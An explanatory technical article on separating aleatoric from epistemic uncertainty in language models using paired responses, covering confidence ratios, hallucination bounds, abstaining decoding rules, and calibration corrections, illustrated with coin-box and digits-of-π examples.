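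In general, y1 leaves the aleatoric part unchanged only on average. For example, a third box might hold equal numbers of fair and two-headed coins, which gives an aleatoric variance of 0.125. A tail shows that the coin is fair, so the aleatoric variance rises to 0.25. A head makes a two-headed coin more likely, so the aleatoric variance falls to about 0.083. Heads come up three times as often as tails, so the average is still 0.125. A tail removes all uncertainty about which kind of coin was drawn, but the total variance of the next toss still rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

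### How much ignorance can one response leave?

Let A be the aleatoric variance of a group. Suppose a model guesses that each coin's true chance of heads equals its first toss, 1 or 0. The error in this guess is the noise in that toss, so its average squared error is A. A model that makes the best use of the toss must do at least as well, and its average squared error is the epistemic variance left after one response. That epistemic variance is therefore at most A on average, so at least half of the remaining variance is aleatoric, whatever the group contains. The same reasoning works for numerical responses, and for labels if we treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

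For yes-or-no responses, the epistemic variance left after one response is exactly E × A ÷ (E + A), which gives 0.16 × 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.0576 for the mixed box. This remainder is never large compared with the noise. When the process has little noise, one response is almost enough to determine p, so little epistemic variance remains. A response reveals much less about p when the process is very noisy, but the noise is then larger than the remaining epistemic variance anyway.

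This guarantee holds on average over first responses, but a particular response can be an exception. Suppose that people asked about a digit name it 80% of the time and otherwise say only whether it is odd or even. The model initially assigns equal probability to all ten digits. If y1 names the digit, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about y2 remain, all of them aleatoric. If y1 is "even", five digits are still possible and 2.58 bits remain, of which 1.86 (72%) are epistemic.

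Johnson and colleagues' model had not learned digit 2,506. When it saw "That's an even number", its probability of producing the same sentence rose from 2.5% to 4.8%. The probability should about double, since half of all digits are even. But five even digits are still possible, so a statement naming the digit would still be mostly a guess.

The guarantee also applies only to variance, not to entropy, and the difference matters when there are many possible responses. Imagine that everyone has two favourite songs out of 1,000 and names one of the two at random whenever asked. One answer reveals one song and leaves the other unknown. About two thirds of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric when measured by variance, summed over the songs, but when measured by entropy, only 1 of the roughly 6 remaining bits is. Text has many possible responses, as the songs do and a coin flip does not, so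 "likely" is a sensible hedge for language models.

All of this assumes a network that has learned to use y1 where it helps.

### Pairs determine the variance measure but only bound the entropy measure

One response leaves some ignorance, but the covariance between paired responses still determines the epistemic variance exactly. This works because the epistemic variance is a property of the whole group, and the pairs show how often responses match across it. For yes-or-no responses, *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) needs only the average of y1 and the average of y1 × y2, which equals the average of p².

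The entropy measure is harder to recover. The natural candidate is the mutual information between the two responses, meaning the average number of bits by which seeing y1 reduces the entropy of y2. This can only underestimate the epistemic uncertainty, as a short derivation shows:

entropy of y2 given y1 ≥ entropy of y2 given y1 and p = entropy of y2 given p.

The inequality holds because extra information cannot raise entropy on average. The equality holds because y1 is useless to someone who already knows p. If we subtract both ends from the entropy of y2 before any response, we get

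reduction from seeing y1 ≤ reduction from knowing p.

The left side is the mutual information between the responses, and the right side is the epistemic uncertainty in the entropy formula. Ahdritz and colleagues show that when the predicted mixture is correct, the right side is also the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. In the mixed box, the left side is 0.320 bits and the right side is 0.531 bits. The two sides are equal if y1 provides all the information about p that is relevant to y2, as in a box of two-headed and two-tailed coins.

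No formula that uses only pairs could close this gap. Consider a new box in which 32% of the coins have two heads, 32% have two tails and 36% are fair. Two tosses of the same coin give two heads with probability 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.41, as in the mixed box, and the probabilities of the other outcomes match too. Both boxes have an epistemic variance of 0.16, but the epistemic uncertainty in bits is 0.64 for the new box and 0.53 for the mixed one. Variance depends only on the averages of p and p², which can be estimated from pairs, whereas entropy also depends on higher powers of p. Four tosses per coin would distinguish the boxes, because the probability of four heads is 0.3425 in the new box and 0.3281 in the mixed one.

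*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) criticises the entropy measure, the mutual information between a response and the unknown p, because it measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Someone who finds every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible seems to know nothing about the coin, yet the measure is only 0.28 bits. It is 1 bit for someone who has narrowed the coin down to two heads or two tails. The objection is weaker under the group definition, because there we want to measure the spread of the true distributions.

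### Unlimited responses and de Finetti's theorem

As the number of responses to the same input grows, the remaining uncertainty approaches the aleatoric part alone. De Finetti's theorem justifies describing repeated responses this way without first assuming that a hidden p exists.

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its elements. For a model that knows only the box, repeated tosses of one coin are exchangeable, since "heads, heads, tails" is as likely as "tails, heads, heads". By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a distribution at random and then drawn every response independently from it. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) stress in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* that the full sequence determines this hidden distribution. For a coin, the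 distribution is given by p, the long-run fraction of heads. Someone who had seen unlimited tosses would know p, so any uncertainty left about the next toss would be aleatoric by definition.

Mittal and colleagues make the same point about normally distributed responses with an unknown mean. The noise cancels out in the average of a very long run of responses, leaving only the uncertainty about the mean.

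The theorem applies only to infinite sequences. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one red and one blue. The two draws are exchangeable, but they never match, so their covariance is negative. No mixture of coins can produce a negative covariance between two tosses of the same coin.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) draws on de Finetti's view that uncertainty comes from data not yet observed, rather than from hidden parameters. For paired responses, this suggests defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that further responses to the same input would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the rest.

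The observed response must be to the same input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the mutual-information term and the part that vanishes with more training data. The proof constructs a case in which no amount of training data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of the right kind eliminates it. Drawing a coin from a box of two-headed and two-tailed coins is similar. Tossing a million other coins does not help predict how the drawn coin will land, but tossing that coin once shows which kind it is.

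### Measuring the noise directly

When responses are numbers, two of them also give a direct estimate of the aleatoric variance. Write each response as the true mean for its input plus an independent error:

y1 = m(x) + e1 and y2 = m(x) + e2.

Subtracting one response from the other cancels the mean m(x), so (y1 − y2)² = (e1 − e2)². The expected value of this square is twice the variance of the errors, so half the squared difference equals the aleatoric variance on average, even if m(x) is unknown. The formula also works for coins. Half the squared difference is 0.5 when two tosses differ and 0 when they match. Tosses differ 18% of the time in the mixed box and 50% of the time in the fair box, which gives the correct variances of 0.09 and 0.25.

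Statisticians have long used this quantity to test whether a model fits. When a data set contains repeated measurements, they split the model's squared errors into "pure error", the scatter of the repeats around their own mean, and "lack of fit", the rest. For two repeats, the pure error is half their squared difference. No function of x could remove the pure error, but a better-shaped function could remove the lack of fit. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, for instance, the lack of fit is large compared with the pure error.

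Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, turn this into an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for each input. Their method has three parts:

- A model learns to predict the squared error that the main predictor makes on data outside its training set.
- Another model learns to predict half the squared difference between two responses. With more than two, it learns to predict their sample variance instead.
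- Subtracting the predicted noise from the predicted error leaves an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

For the parcels that weigh 8 kg or 12 kg, a predictor that always outputs 10 kg has an expected squared error of 5. Half the squared difference between two readings averages 1, and subtracting it leaves an epistemic part of 4, which equals the covariance between the readings. Subtraction and covariance give different answers if the predictor is miscalibrated. If it always outputs 11 kg, its expected squared error is 6, and subtraction gives 5. The covariance is still 4 because it measures only the spread among the parcels. Subtraction therefore covers the predictor's actual error, including any that comes from a small training sample.

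In practice, a single squared difference is a very noisy measurement. With normally distributed errors, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the variance it estimates, so the second model must average over many inputs. Lahlou and colleagues demonstrated the method on a one-dimensional function with added noise, drawing a second response at each training point. They used a simple linear model for the noise to avoid overfitting, and they needed additional data from outside the training set to learn the total error. Some of the resulting epistemic estimates were negative, because the predicted noise can exceed the predicted error it is subtracted from. They recommend clipping such values before using them.

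## What does dividing out the remaining noise measure?

A response can have a low probability because the model has little evidence for it, or because it is one of many equally good responses. The confidence ratio tells these cases apart. For a response y to an input x,

confidence ratio = p̂(y|x) ÷ p̂(y|y, x).

The probability of y before it has appeared as the first response is divided by its probability afterwards. Johnson and colleagues call this ratio "cheat-corrected epistemic confidence" and set it to zero when the numerator is zero. The ratio is 1 if seeing the first response doesn't change the probability of y, and it falls towards 0 the more that response raises it. For heads, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 in the fair box and 0.5 ÷ 0.82 = 0.61 in the mixed box.

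### Why unpredictable wording cancels

One example is the statement "That's spelled S E V E N" about a digit of π that a model has not learned. The digit may not be seven, and even if it is, a respondent could describe it in many other ways.

Let q be the probability that the digit is seven, according to the model, and let w be the probability that a respondent makes exactly this statement when the digit is seven. Before the model sees a response, the statement has probability w × q. Once the statement has appeared as the first response, the digit must be seven, so q rises to 1. The next respondent's choice of words is as unpredictable as before, so w stays the same. The ratio is therefore

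(w × q) ÷ (w × 1) = q.

Since w cancels, its size doesn't affect the ratio. If the model has learned the digit, q is close to 1 and so is the ratio, even for a statement that only one respondent in a million would make.

Johnson and colleagues publish the figures for this statement about digit 2,506. The natural logarithm of its probability is −6.109 (0.22%) as a first response and −3.747 (2.36%) as a repetition. Dividing two probabilities corresponds to subtracting their logarithms, so the ratio is exp(−6.109 + 3.747) = exp(−2.362) = 0.094.

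The researchers generated the training statements from a grammar with fixed probabilities, so we can also calculate w, the probability that a respondent uses exactly these words when the digit is seven. It is 2.8%. The first probability, 0.22%, is about 8% of w, so the model initially gave seven about an 8% chance. The second probability is 84% of w. A perfect pair predictor would have reached 100%, because the first response identifies the digit. The published ratio of 0.094 is therefore slightly too high.

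The next table compares statements about this digit with true statements about digit 236, an eight, which the model had learned.

| Digit | Statement | As first response | As repetition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,506 | "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.36% | 0.094 |
| 2,506 | "Sure, that's six" | 0.82% | 3.24% | 0.25 |
| 2,506 | "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.51% | 1.80% | 0.28 |
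| 2,506 | "That's an even number" | 2.55% | 4.77% | 0.53 |
| 236 | "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.79% | 0.84% | 0.93 |
| 236 | "That is 8" | 1.92% | 1.94% | 0.99 |

If all ten digits were equally likely, the ratio for digit 2,506 should be 0.1 for a statement that is true of one digit. It should be 0.3 for "spelled with 5 letters", which is true of three, seven and eight, and 0.5 for "an even number". Most of the published ratios are close to these values. The exception is six, to which the model gave more than an equal share of the probability.

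The raw probabilities would be a poor guide to the model's epistemic uncertainty. "Sure, that's six" and "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" are almost equally probable as first responses, but the model has epistemic uncertainty only about the first. "That's an even number" is three times as probable as the true statement about five letters, although for digit 2,506 that claim is little better than a coin flip.

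### The squared mean divided by the mean square

The cancellation argument assumes that a statement is either false or has a fixed probability w. For a calibrated pair predictor, an exact formula holds without that assumption. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ratio by p̂(y|x) gives

confidence ratio = p̂(y|x)² ÷ p̂(y, y|x).

Calibration makes p̂(y|x) the average of p(y|x) over the group. As shown earlier, it also makes p̂(y, y|x) the average of p(y|x)². Therefore

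confidence ratio = (average of p(y|x))² ÷ average of p(y|x)².

If m is the average and V is the epistemic variance, the mean square is m² + V and the ratio is m² ÷ (m² + V). A variance can't be negative, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only when V is zero, meaning every input in the group has the same true probability of y and the model's prediction is right for all of them. The ratio is never smaller than p̂(y|x), because the denominator p̂(y|y, x) is at most 1. Ratios above 1 occur in practice, but only a miscalibrated model can produce them.

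Johnson and colleagues justify the division by arguing that the remaining noise is mainly aleatoric. But the formula holds even when some of that noise is epistemic. For example, some of it is epistemic after one head from the mixed box, and the ratio there is exactly 0.25 ÷ 0.41 = 0.61.

The leftover ignorance does change the meaning of the denominator. For the statement about seven, the denominator is close to w, the true probability of those words when the digit is seven. In the mixed box it is 0.82, which is not the true chance of heads for any coin. "Dividing out the noise" therefore describes the first case well but the second only loosely. In both cases, the ratio measures how much the true probabilities vary within the group relative to their average.

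### Division compared with subtraction

The epistemic variance is the difference between the same two quantities. For heads in the mixed box, the difference is 0.16 and the ratio is 0.61. The epistemic share of the total variance is a third number, 64%.

The variance measures the absolute error in the predicted probability, whereas the ratio measures the error relative to the prediction. The two can rank texts in opposite orders. The epistemic variance is about 0.00005 for "That's spelled S E V E N" and about 0.0006, twelve times as large, for "That's an even number", so the absolute error is smaller for the spelling statement. However, that statement's ratio is only 0.094, compared with 0.53 for the other, which means its relative error is larger.

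The typical error in the predicted probability of the seven statement is only 0.7 percentage points, because no exact sentence is ever very likely. But the prediction itself is only 0.22%, so the error is about three times the prediction. The variance is the better measure for judging how often respondents will use that sentence, while the ratio is better for judging whether it could be a real answer.

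Multiplying every true probability in a group by the same constant changes the variance but not the ratio. If each probability becomes a tenth as large, the variance becomes a hundredth as large. The ratio therefore suits language models, where having more ways to word a statement can make every statement less probable without changing the model's epistemic uncertainty about the subject.

The ratio also depends on which response we ask about. Suppose half the coins in a box never land heads and the other half land heads 10% of the time. The epistemic variance is 0.0025 for both heads and tails, because the two variances are always equal when there are only two outcomes. But the confidence ratio is 0.5 for heads and 0.997 for tails, because heads is impossible for half the coins, while every coin lands tails at least 90% of the time.

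Subtraction carries over more naturally to numerical responses. Foglia and colleagues relate their covariance between two numerical responses to the pair covariance used for labels by multiplying each entry of the latter by y1 × y2 and adding up the results. For coin tosses, only the entry for two heads remains nonzero, so the sum is again 0.16.

Dividing the corresponding averages would be less useful, because the ratio would depend on where the scale's zero is set. For the parcels weighing 8 kg or 12 kg, the squared mean is 100 and the average product of two readings is 104, so the ratio is 0.96. If the scale showed only the weight above 8 kg, these figures would be 4 and 8, and the ratio would be 0.5. The covariance is 4 in both cases. Probabilities have a natural zero, so the confidence ratio avoids this problem.

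### An interval around the predicted probability

For calibrated pair predictors, the variance and the ratio each come with a guarantee. The variance gives the Chebyshev interval mentioned earlier. Weaker guarantees are possible without calibration.

Within a group, the true probability p(y|x) has mean p̂(y|x) and variance V, so the prediction's average squared error is V. Choose a failure rate β, such as 5%. If more than a fraction β of the inputs had a squared error of at least V/β, those inputs alone would bring the average above V. At most a fraction β can therefore have a true probability that differs from the prediction by √(V/β) or more. This gives the interval

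p̂(y|x) ± √(V/β),

which contains the true probability for at least a fraction 1 − β of the group. The argument makes no assumption about how the true probabilities are distributed.

This generality makes the interval wide. For the mixed box with β = 0.05, the half-width is √(0.16/0.05) = 1.79, so the interval runs from −1.29 to 2.29 and excludes no probability. It excludes some probabilities only if we accept a failure rate above 64%. At a failure rate of 5%, the interval around a prediction of 50% excludes some probabilities only if the epistemic variance is below 0.0125, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points.

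A box of 100 coins shows why the interval has to be so wide. Suppose 96 of the coins are fair, two have two heads and two have two tails. The epistemic variance is 0.01, and the interval at β = 0.05 runs from about 5% to 95%. Even an interval this wide misses the four unfair coins. If we know only the mean and variance, we cannot rule out a box in which one coin in twenty is that far from 50%.

More information about the distribution allows a narrower interval. For yes-or-no responses, Ahdritz and colleagues replace the squared error with a higher even power k, which gives a half-width of

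(average of the k-th power of the error ÷ β)^(1/k).

With k = 2, this is the interval above. With k = 4, the half-width for the mixed box falls from 1.79 to 0.85, but the interval still excludes nothing. Estimating the fourth power also requires more than two responses per input.

The 95% refers to the inputs in a group. For any one coin, the true chance of heads either is in the interval or isn't. The guarantee holds if someone selects inputs using only the model's outputs, for example by keeping those with a low reported variance. But it fails if the selection uses information the model lacks. For example, if someone recognises the four trick coins and selects only those, none of their true chances of heads will be in the interval.

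### A bound on statistical hallucinations

When there are many possible responses, avoiding those that the real process would never give may matter more than knowing the exact probability of each one. Johnson and colleagues define a statistical hallucination as a generated response y for which p(y|x) = 0. This includes false claims that the respondents would never make and unsafe actions that human experts would always avoid. But a false claim that some respondents make is not a statistical hallucination, because its true probability is above zero.

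The confidence ratio limits how often these hallucinations occur. It gives an upper bound on h, the fraction of a group for which y is impossible.

1. The impossible cases contribute nothing to the average m, so the average of p(y|x) over the other cases is m ÷ (1 − h).
2. The average of a square is at least the square of the average. Over those other cases, the average of p(y|x)² is therefore at least m² ÷ (1 − h)².
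3. Those cases make up a fraction 1 − h of the group, so the mean square over the whole group is at least m² ÷ (1 − h). Rearranging gives 1 − h ≥ m² ÷ mean square, and the right-hand side is the confidence ratio.

The probability that y is a hallucination is therefore at most 1 minus its confidence ratio. If a system gives many responses, we can average over them:

hallucination rate ≤ 1 − average confidence ratio.

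For example, if a calibrated model gives three responses with ratios of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.93, the expected share of hallucinations among them is at most 4%.

The next table applies the bound to a system that always answers "heads".

| | Fair box | Mixed box | Two-headed and two-tailed coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predicted chance after one head | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1 |
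| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Confidence ratio for heads | 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Bound on hallucination rate | 0 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Actual hallucination rate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The bound is exact for the box with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, where heads is impossible for half the coins. It is also exact in the X-ray example of Ahdritz and colleagues when every scan clearly shows whether a cast is needed but the model can't read it. The ratio for "cast" is then 0.5, and half the scans show that no cast is needed.

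For the mixed box, the bound is 0.39 although every coin can land heads. No bound that uses only pairs could be lower. In another box, 39% of the coins could have two tails and the other 61% could land heads 82% of the time. The chance of heads on one toss would again be 0.5, and the chance of two heads would again be 0.41. Pairs of tosses from the two boxes would have the same distribution, so any bound calculated from pairs must be the same for both. That bound must be at least 0.39, because heads is impossible for 39% of the coins in the second box.

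The new box also shows when the bound is tight in general. The second step of the derivation is exact if y has the same true probability in every case where it is possible. Johnson and colleagues point out that the statements about π nearly meet this condition. A given statement is either false or has the same probability for every digit of which it is true. This is why q, the chance that a statement is true, matched the ratio in the worked example.

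### Decoding rules that use the ratio

A decoding rule is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an actual response. If a rule gives only responses with a ratio of at least 1 − β, the average ratio is at least 1 − β too, so the hallucination rate is at most β. Johnson and colleagues propose three such rules:

- **Filtering** draws a response with any ordinary sampling method and gives no answer if the ratio is too low.
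- **Rejection sampling** keeps drawing responses from p̂(y|x) until one has a high enough ratio.
- **Constrained search** considers all responses with a high enough ratio and outputs the one with the highest p̂(y|x). If there are none, it gives no answer.

The limit of β applies to the responses that the system gives, so a system that rarely answers can still meet it. The rule must also depend on the input only through the pair predictor's outputs, for the same reason as with the trick coins. Standard methods such as beam search, which builds several likely texts in parallel, satisfy this condition. A rule that also consulted a second model might not, because the second model could distinguish inputs for which the pair predictor gives the same outputs.

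Digit 2,506 shows how differently the rules can behave. With β = 0.05, a response needs a ratio of at least 0.95. None of the statements about this digit in the table comes close, so filtering would give no answer after drawing any of them. But the researchers' grammar also produces "Reply hazy, try again" 1% of the time for every digit, so a calibrated model would give that response a ratio of 1. Rejection sampling would discard statements about the digit, perhaps a hundred or so, until it happened to draw this response. Constrained search would also find it.

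A high ratio means only that the model accurately estimates how likely the real process is to give a response. As the example shows, that response may still be uninformative. Here the outcome is sensible because a non-committal reply is a good answer to a question the model can't answer. If no such reply existed, filtering and constrained search would return nothing, and rejection sampling would run forever without a limit on attempts.

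Constrained search is also difficult in practice because no one can score every possible text. In a navigation task, Johnson and colleagues approximated the search by drawing 6,400 samples and choosing the most probable one that passed the test.

### Why the rules can reject true answers

The bound is only an upper limit, so a response with a low ratio may still be true. With β = 0.05, the rules would reject "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" for digit 236 because its ratio is 0.93, even though the statement is true and the model had learned the digit. A less strict limit of 10% would accept it.

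The problem is more serious when the model doesn't know how people usually phrase answers to a particular question. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities from two websites but can't tell which site a question comes from. One site supplies a tenth of the questions and asks its respondents to write full sentences. "The capital of France is Paris" has a probability of 30% on that site and 1% on the other. The average probability is 3.9% and the mean square is 0.00909, so the ratio is 0.039² ÷ 0.00909 = 0.17. The bound allows a hallucination rate of up to 83% for this sentence, even though it is true and possible on both sites.

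An unusual phrasing lowers the ratio only when the phrasing depends on something that both respondents share and the model doesn't know. If the sentence had a probability of 1% on both sites, its ratio would be 1. The ratio would also be 1 if the preference for full sentences varied from person to person instead of from site to site, because such variation is aleatoric. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that cases where phrasing lowers the ratio make it a conservative guide to hallucination, though it remains useful as a general measure of uncertainty.

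Long answers make the problem worse. If several features of an answer are uncertain under the model and vary independently across the group, the ratio for the whole answer is the product of the ratios for each feature. Ten features with a ratio of 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A long answer could therefore fail the test because of many small uncertainties about style, even if none of its facts were uncertain under the model.

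Some other methods avoid this problem by drawing several answers from the model, grouping those that mean the same thing and preferring the largest group. Johnson and colleagues note that such methods, unlike the confidence ratio, can ignore differences that don't matter for the task. But someone has to specify which answers count as equivalent, and the methods don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If respondents give many different answers to a question, the largest group will be small even when the model knows the true response distribution exactly.

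## How can the estimates be checked and corrected when the model is miscalibrated?

The guarantees for the epistemic variance and the confidence ratio assume a calibrated pair predictor, and no real network is perfectly calibrated. Some miscalibration is visible in the outputs, as a negative variance or a confidence ratio above 1. Johnson and colleagues found extreme cases in their model of the digits of π. The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight, but one sampled response described it as "spelled with 8 letters". This response had a probability of about 0.013% as a first response and a far smaller probability of being repeated, which made the ratio about 15,000. A filter that accepts every ratio above 0.95 would accept this false statement. The researchers therefore recommend accepting only ratios within β of 1.

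Other failures, such as a network never learning to use y1, can be detected only by comparing the outputs with real responses. Johnson and colleagues therefore hold out some paired responses from training. These pairs can be used to check any model's estimates, including those of an ensemble trained only on single responses.

### Multiplying two residuals

A residual is a response minus its prediction. Let p be a coin's true chance of heads and p̂ the predicted chance, and count heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the two tosses are independent, the product of their residuals has the average

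average of (y1 − p̂)(y2 − p̂) = (p − p̂)².

The derivation takes two steps. For independent quantities, the average of a product equals the product of the averages, and each residual has the average p − p̂. The right-hand side is the squared error of the prediction, which nobody can observe directly because nobody knows p. Squaring a single residual gives a different result:

average of (y1 − p̂)² = (p − p̂)² + p(1 − p).

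The extra term is the aleatoric variance. It appears because a toss is not independent of itself.

Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a model that predicts 50%.

| Two tosses | Probability | Product of residuals | Square of first residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads, tails | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails, heads | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails, tails | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
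| Average | | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The prediction is off by 0.4, and the product of the two residuals correctly averages 0.4² = 0.16. For a fair coin, the same prediction would be perfect, and the product averages zero. The squared residual is 0.25 for any coin, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

The product is closely related to the subtraction method of Lahlou and colleagues. The product of any two residuals equals the mean of their squares minus half the squared difference between the responses. The subtracted term is the direct estimate of the noise. Both methods include any error in the model's average prediction, which the pair covariance leaves out. The identity also holds for numerical responses, with the true mean in place of p.

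The pairs must not be in the model's training data. A network that had memorised y1 and predicted it would have a first residual of zero, so every product would be zero and the network would seem perfect. The check also needs many pairs, because a single product is mostly noise. For the fair box and a prediction of 50%, every product is either 0.25 or −0.25. The average over 10,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.0025, equal to the squared error of a prediction that is off by five percentage points.

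### Correcting the intervals

When the reported variance V is wrong, Johnson and colleagues use the residual products to correct the Chebyshev interval, p̂ ± √(V/β), where β is the accepted failure rate. Their algorithm handles yes-or-no responses and works with any prediction and any variance estimate, however poor.

1. Choose a small floor ε, and raise every variance estimate below ε to ε. Call the result v.
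2. For each held-out pair, divide the product of the residuals by v.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average of these quotients. This limit is the correction factor, γ.
4. For a new input, report the interval p̂ ± √(γv/β).

If the predictions and variances are right, the average quotient is close to 1 given enough pairs, and the interval barely changes. If a model instead predicts 50% for every coin in the mixed box and reports a variance of 0.04, when the correct variance is 0.16, each quotient is 6.25 or −6.25, and their average is 0.16 ÷ 0.04 = 4. The correction factor approaches 4 as pairs accumulate, which doubles the width of the interval to what the correct variance would have given. If the model had reported 0.25, the factor would approach 0.64 and narrow the interval.

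The proof starts from the identity, which makes the average quotient equal to the average of (p − p̂)² ÷ v. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches its average divided by β at most a fraction β of the time. The true probability lies inside the interval whenever (p − p̂)² ÷ v is below γ/β. The proof places no restrictions on the process that generates the responses. Barber's limit on such assumption-free intervals does not apply, because every held-out input has two responses.

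The guarantee allows for two kinds of error. The held-out pairs can be unrepresentative by chance, making γ too small, with probability at most α. If γ is large enough, at most a fraction β of new inputs have a true probability outside their interval.

That fraction is an average over all inputs, so coverage of 95% could mean 100% for nine tenths of the inputs and only 50% for the rest. With a calibrated pair predictor, a user could safely keep only the inputs with a low reported variance, but after this correction the same selection might pick out exactly the tenth with poor coverage. Johnson and colleagues suggest sorting the model's outputs into a limited number of bins in advance and calculating a separate correction for each, which requires enough pairs in every bin.

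More held-out pairs make γ more precise but don't shrink the intervals to a point. If the model cannot distinguish the coins in the mixed box, the half-width stays at about √(0.16/β) however many pairs we collect, and only a better model can narrow it.

### Choosing the variance floor

The floor is there because the algorithm divides by the reported variance. If a model's estimates are right for 99% of inputs, but for the other 1% it reports almost no variance and is off by 20 percentage points, then with a floor of 0.0001 each bad input has an average quotient of 0.04 ÷ 0.0001 = 400. These inputs raise the overall average from about 1 to about 5, which makes every interval more than twice as wide. With a floor of 0.0025, the average quotient for the bad inputs is 16, and the overall average stays below 1.2.

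A low floor also makes γ harder to estimate, since the quotients can be as large as 1/ε. Johnson and colleagues illustrated the method with a million pairs, a floor of 0.0004 and α = 5%. At those settings, Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest way to calculate the confidence limit, adds about 6 to the average quotient. Raising the floor to 0.0025 reduces this to about 1. A more complex method, which treats the estimation as a series of bets, gave considerably tighter limits.

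They also tried extreme floors. At 0.001², the correction factor became very large and the intervals very wide. At 0.5², the largest variance a probability can have, the floor replaced every estimate, so all the intervals had the same width. Such intervals still meet the coverage target on average, but they are too wide where the model is accurate and can be too narrow where it is not. The coverage guarantee holds for any floor fixed in advance, so the choice affects only how useful the intervals are.

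### Checking the mean and the variance separately

A single correction factor can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model predicts 60% for every coin in the mixed box, with a variance of 0.17. Its average squared error is also 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from the spread and 0.01 from the wrong average. The correction factor therefore approaches 1 and the intervals are valid, even though both the 60% and the 0.17 are wrong.

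Ciosek and colleagues define an error measure that catches this. A model gives each input a score, which consists of a predicted mean m and an epistemic variance σ². Among all the inputs with the same score, let η1 be the average of p and η2 the average of p². If the score is right, η1 equals m and η2 equals m² + σ². The second-order calibration error adds the two discrepancies:

average of |η1 − m| + average of |η2 − (m² + σ²)|.

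For the model above, the average of p (η1) is 0.5 and the average of p² (η2) is 0.41, while the score implies 0.6 and 0.53, so the error is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. An ensemble whose members all predict 50% has an error of 0 + 0.16 = 0.16 on the mixed box and zero on the fair box. We can estimate both averages from held-out pairs by averaging y1 for η1 and y1 × y2 for η2.

η1 and η2 are hard to estimate because real scores are decimals that rarely repeat, so there may be only one pair of responses for each score. Ciosek and colleagues show that without some further restriction, the worst-case error of any estimate may not shrink to zero as the data grow. Their argument builds on earlier work showing that no test can reliably detect ordinary miscalibration if the only assumption is that the calibration function is continuous. This result carries over because the second-order error is exactly twice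 the ordinary calibration error when every true probability is 0 or 1 and the model reports σ² = m(1 − m).

Ahdritz and colleagues sort inputs into fixed buckets. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a little random noise to both parts of the score. The noise follows a bell-shaped distribution called the hyperbolic secant, and its width h is the method's main setting. Each noisy score then mixes inputs whose original scores were close together. This makes η1 and η2 smooth enough functions of the score for polynomials of modest degree to approximate them very closely. Ciosek and colleagues fit one polynomial to y1 and another to y1 × y2.

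With n pairs and a fixed h, the expected error of this estimate is at most a constant times (log n)^1.5 ÷ √n. The paper also proves that no method can do better than a constant times 1/√n. The proof compares a process in which every response is a "yes" with probability 1/16 to one in which the probability is slightly higher. Data from n pairs cannot reliably distinguish two probabilities that differ by less than about 1/√n, and the calibration errors of the two processes differ by a similar amount. Apart from the logarithmic factor, the method's error therefore shrinks at the best possible rate, and halving it takes roughly four times as many pairs.

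The drawback of this speed is that the guarantee covers only the noisy scores, so anyone who wants it must use those scores in practice too. A wide noise distribution makes estimation easier but blurs the model's predictions, so Ciosek and colleagues advise choosing the largest h that does not noticeably harm performance on separate data. Their method's error shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as with fixed buckets, but their method does not require anyone to choose the buckets.

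### Second-order Platt scaling

Once we have η1 and η2, we can also correct the scores. Platt scaling is a standard repair for ordinary classifiers, which fits a curve from the model's outputs to corrected probabilities. Second-order Platt scaling does this for both parts of the score:

(m, σ²) becomes (η1, η2 − η1²).

For the mixed box, this changes both (0.6, 0.17) and (0.5, 0) to the correct values, (0.5, 0.16). The corrected scores are perfectly second-order calibrated if η1 and η2 are known exactly, and their expected calibration error shrinks at the rate given above if η1 and η2 are estimated from n pairs. The two fitted polynomials can give inconsistent estimates, so the researchers limit the estimate of η2 to values between η1² and η1, which keeps the variance within its possible range.

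The correction cannot separate inputs that share a score. If a model gives the coins in both boxes the score (0.5, 0), and the boxes contribute equally, every coin receives the corrected variance 0.08. This is correct for the combined group but too high for the fair box and too low for the mixed one. Training on pairs, however, can teach the network to tell the boxes apart.

Ciosek and colleagues ran four experiments, three of them with simulated responses. The first measured how quickly the estimated calibration error approached the true one for an ensemble of five networks. With a polynomial fit, the gap shrank roughly as n^−0.7 between 500 and 50,000 pairs, somewhat faster than the theory requires. For buckets and for a method that averages nearby scores, the exponents were between −0.33 and −0.55. The polynomial fit was more accurate at every sample size, though it was simpler than the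 version in the proofs.

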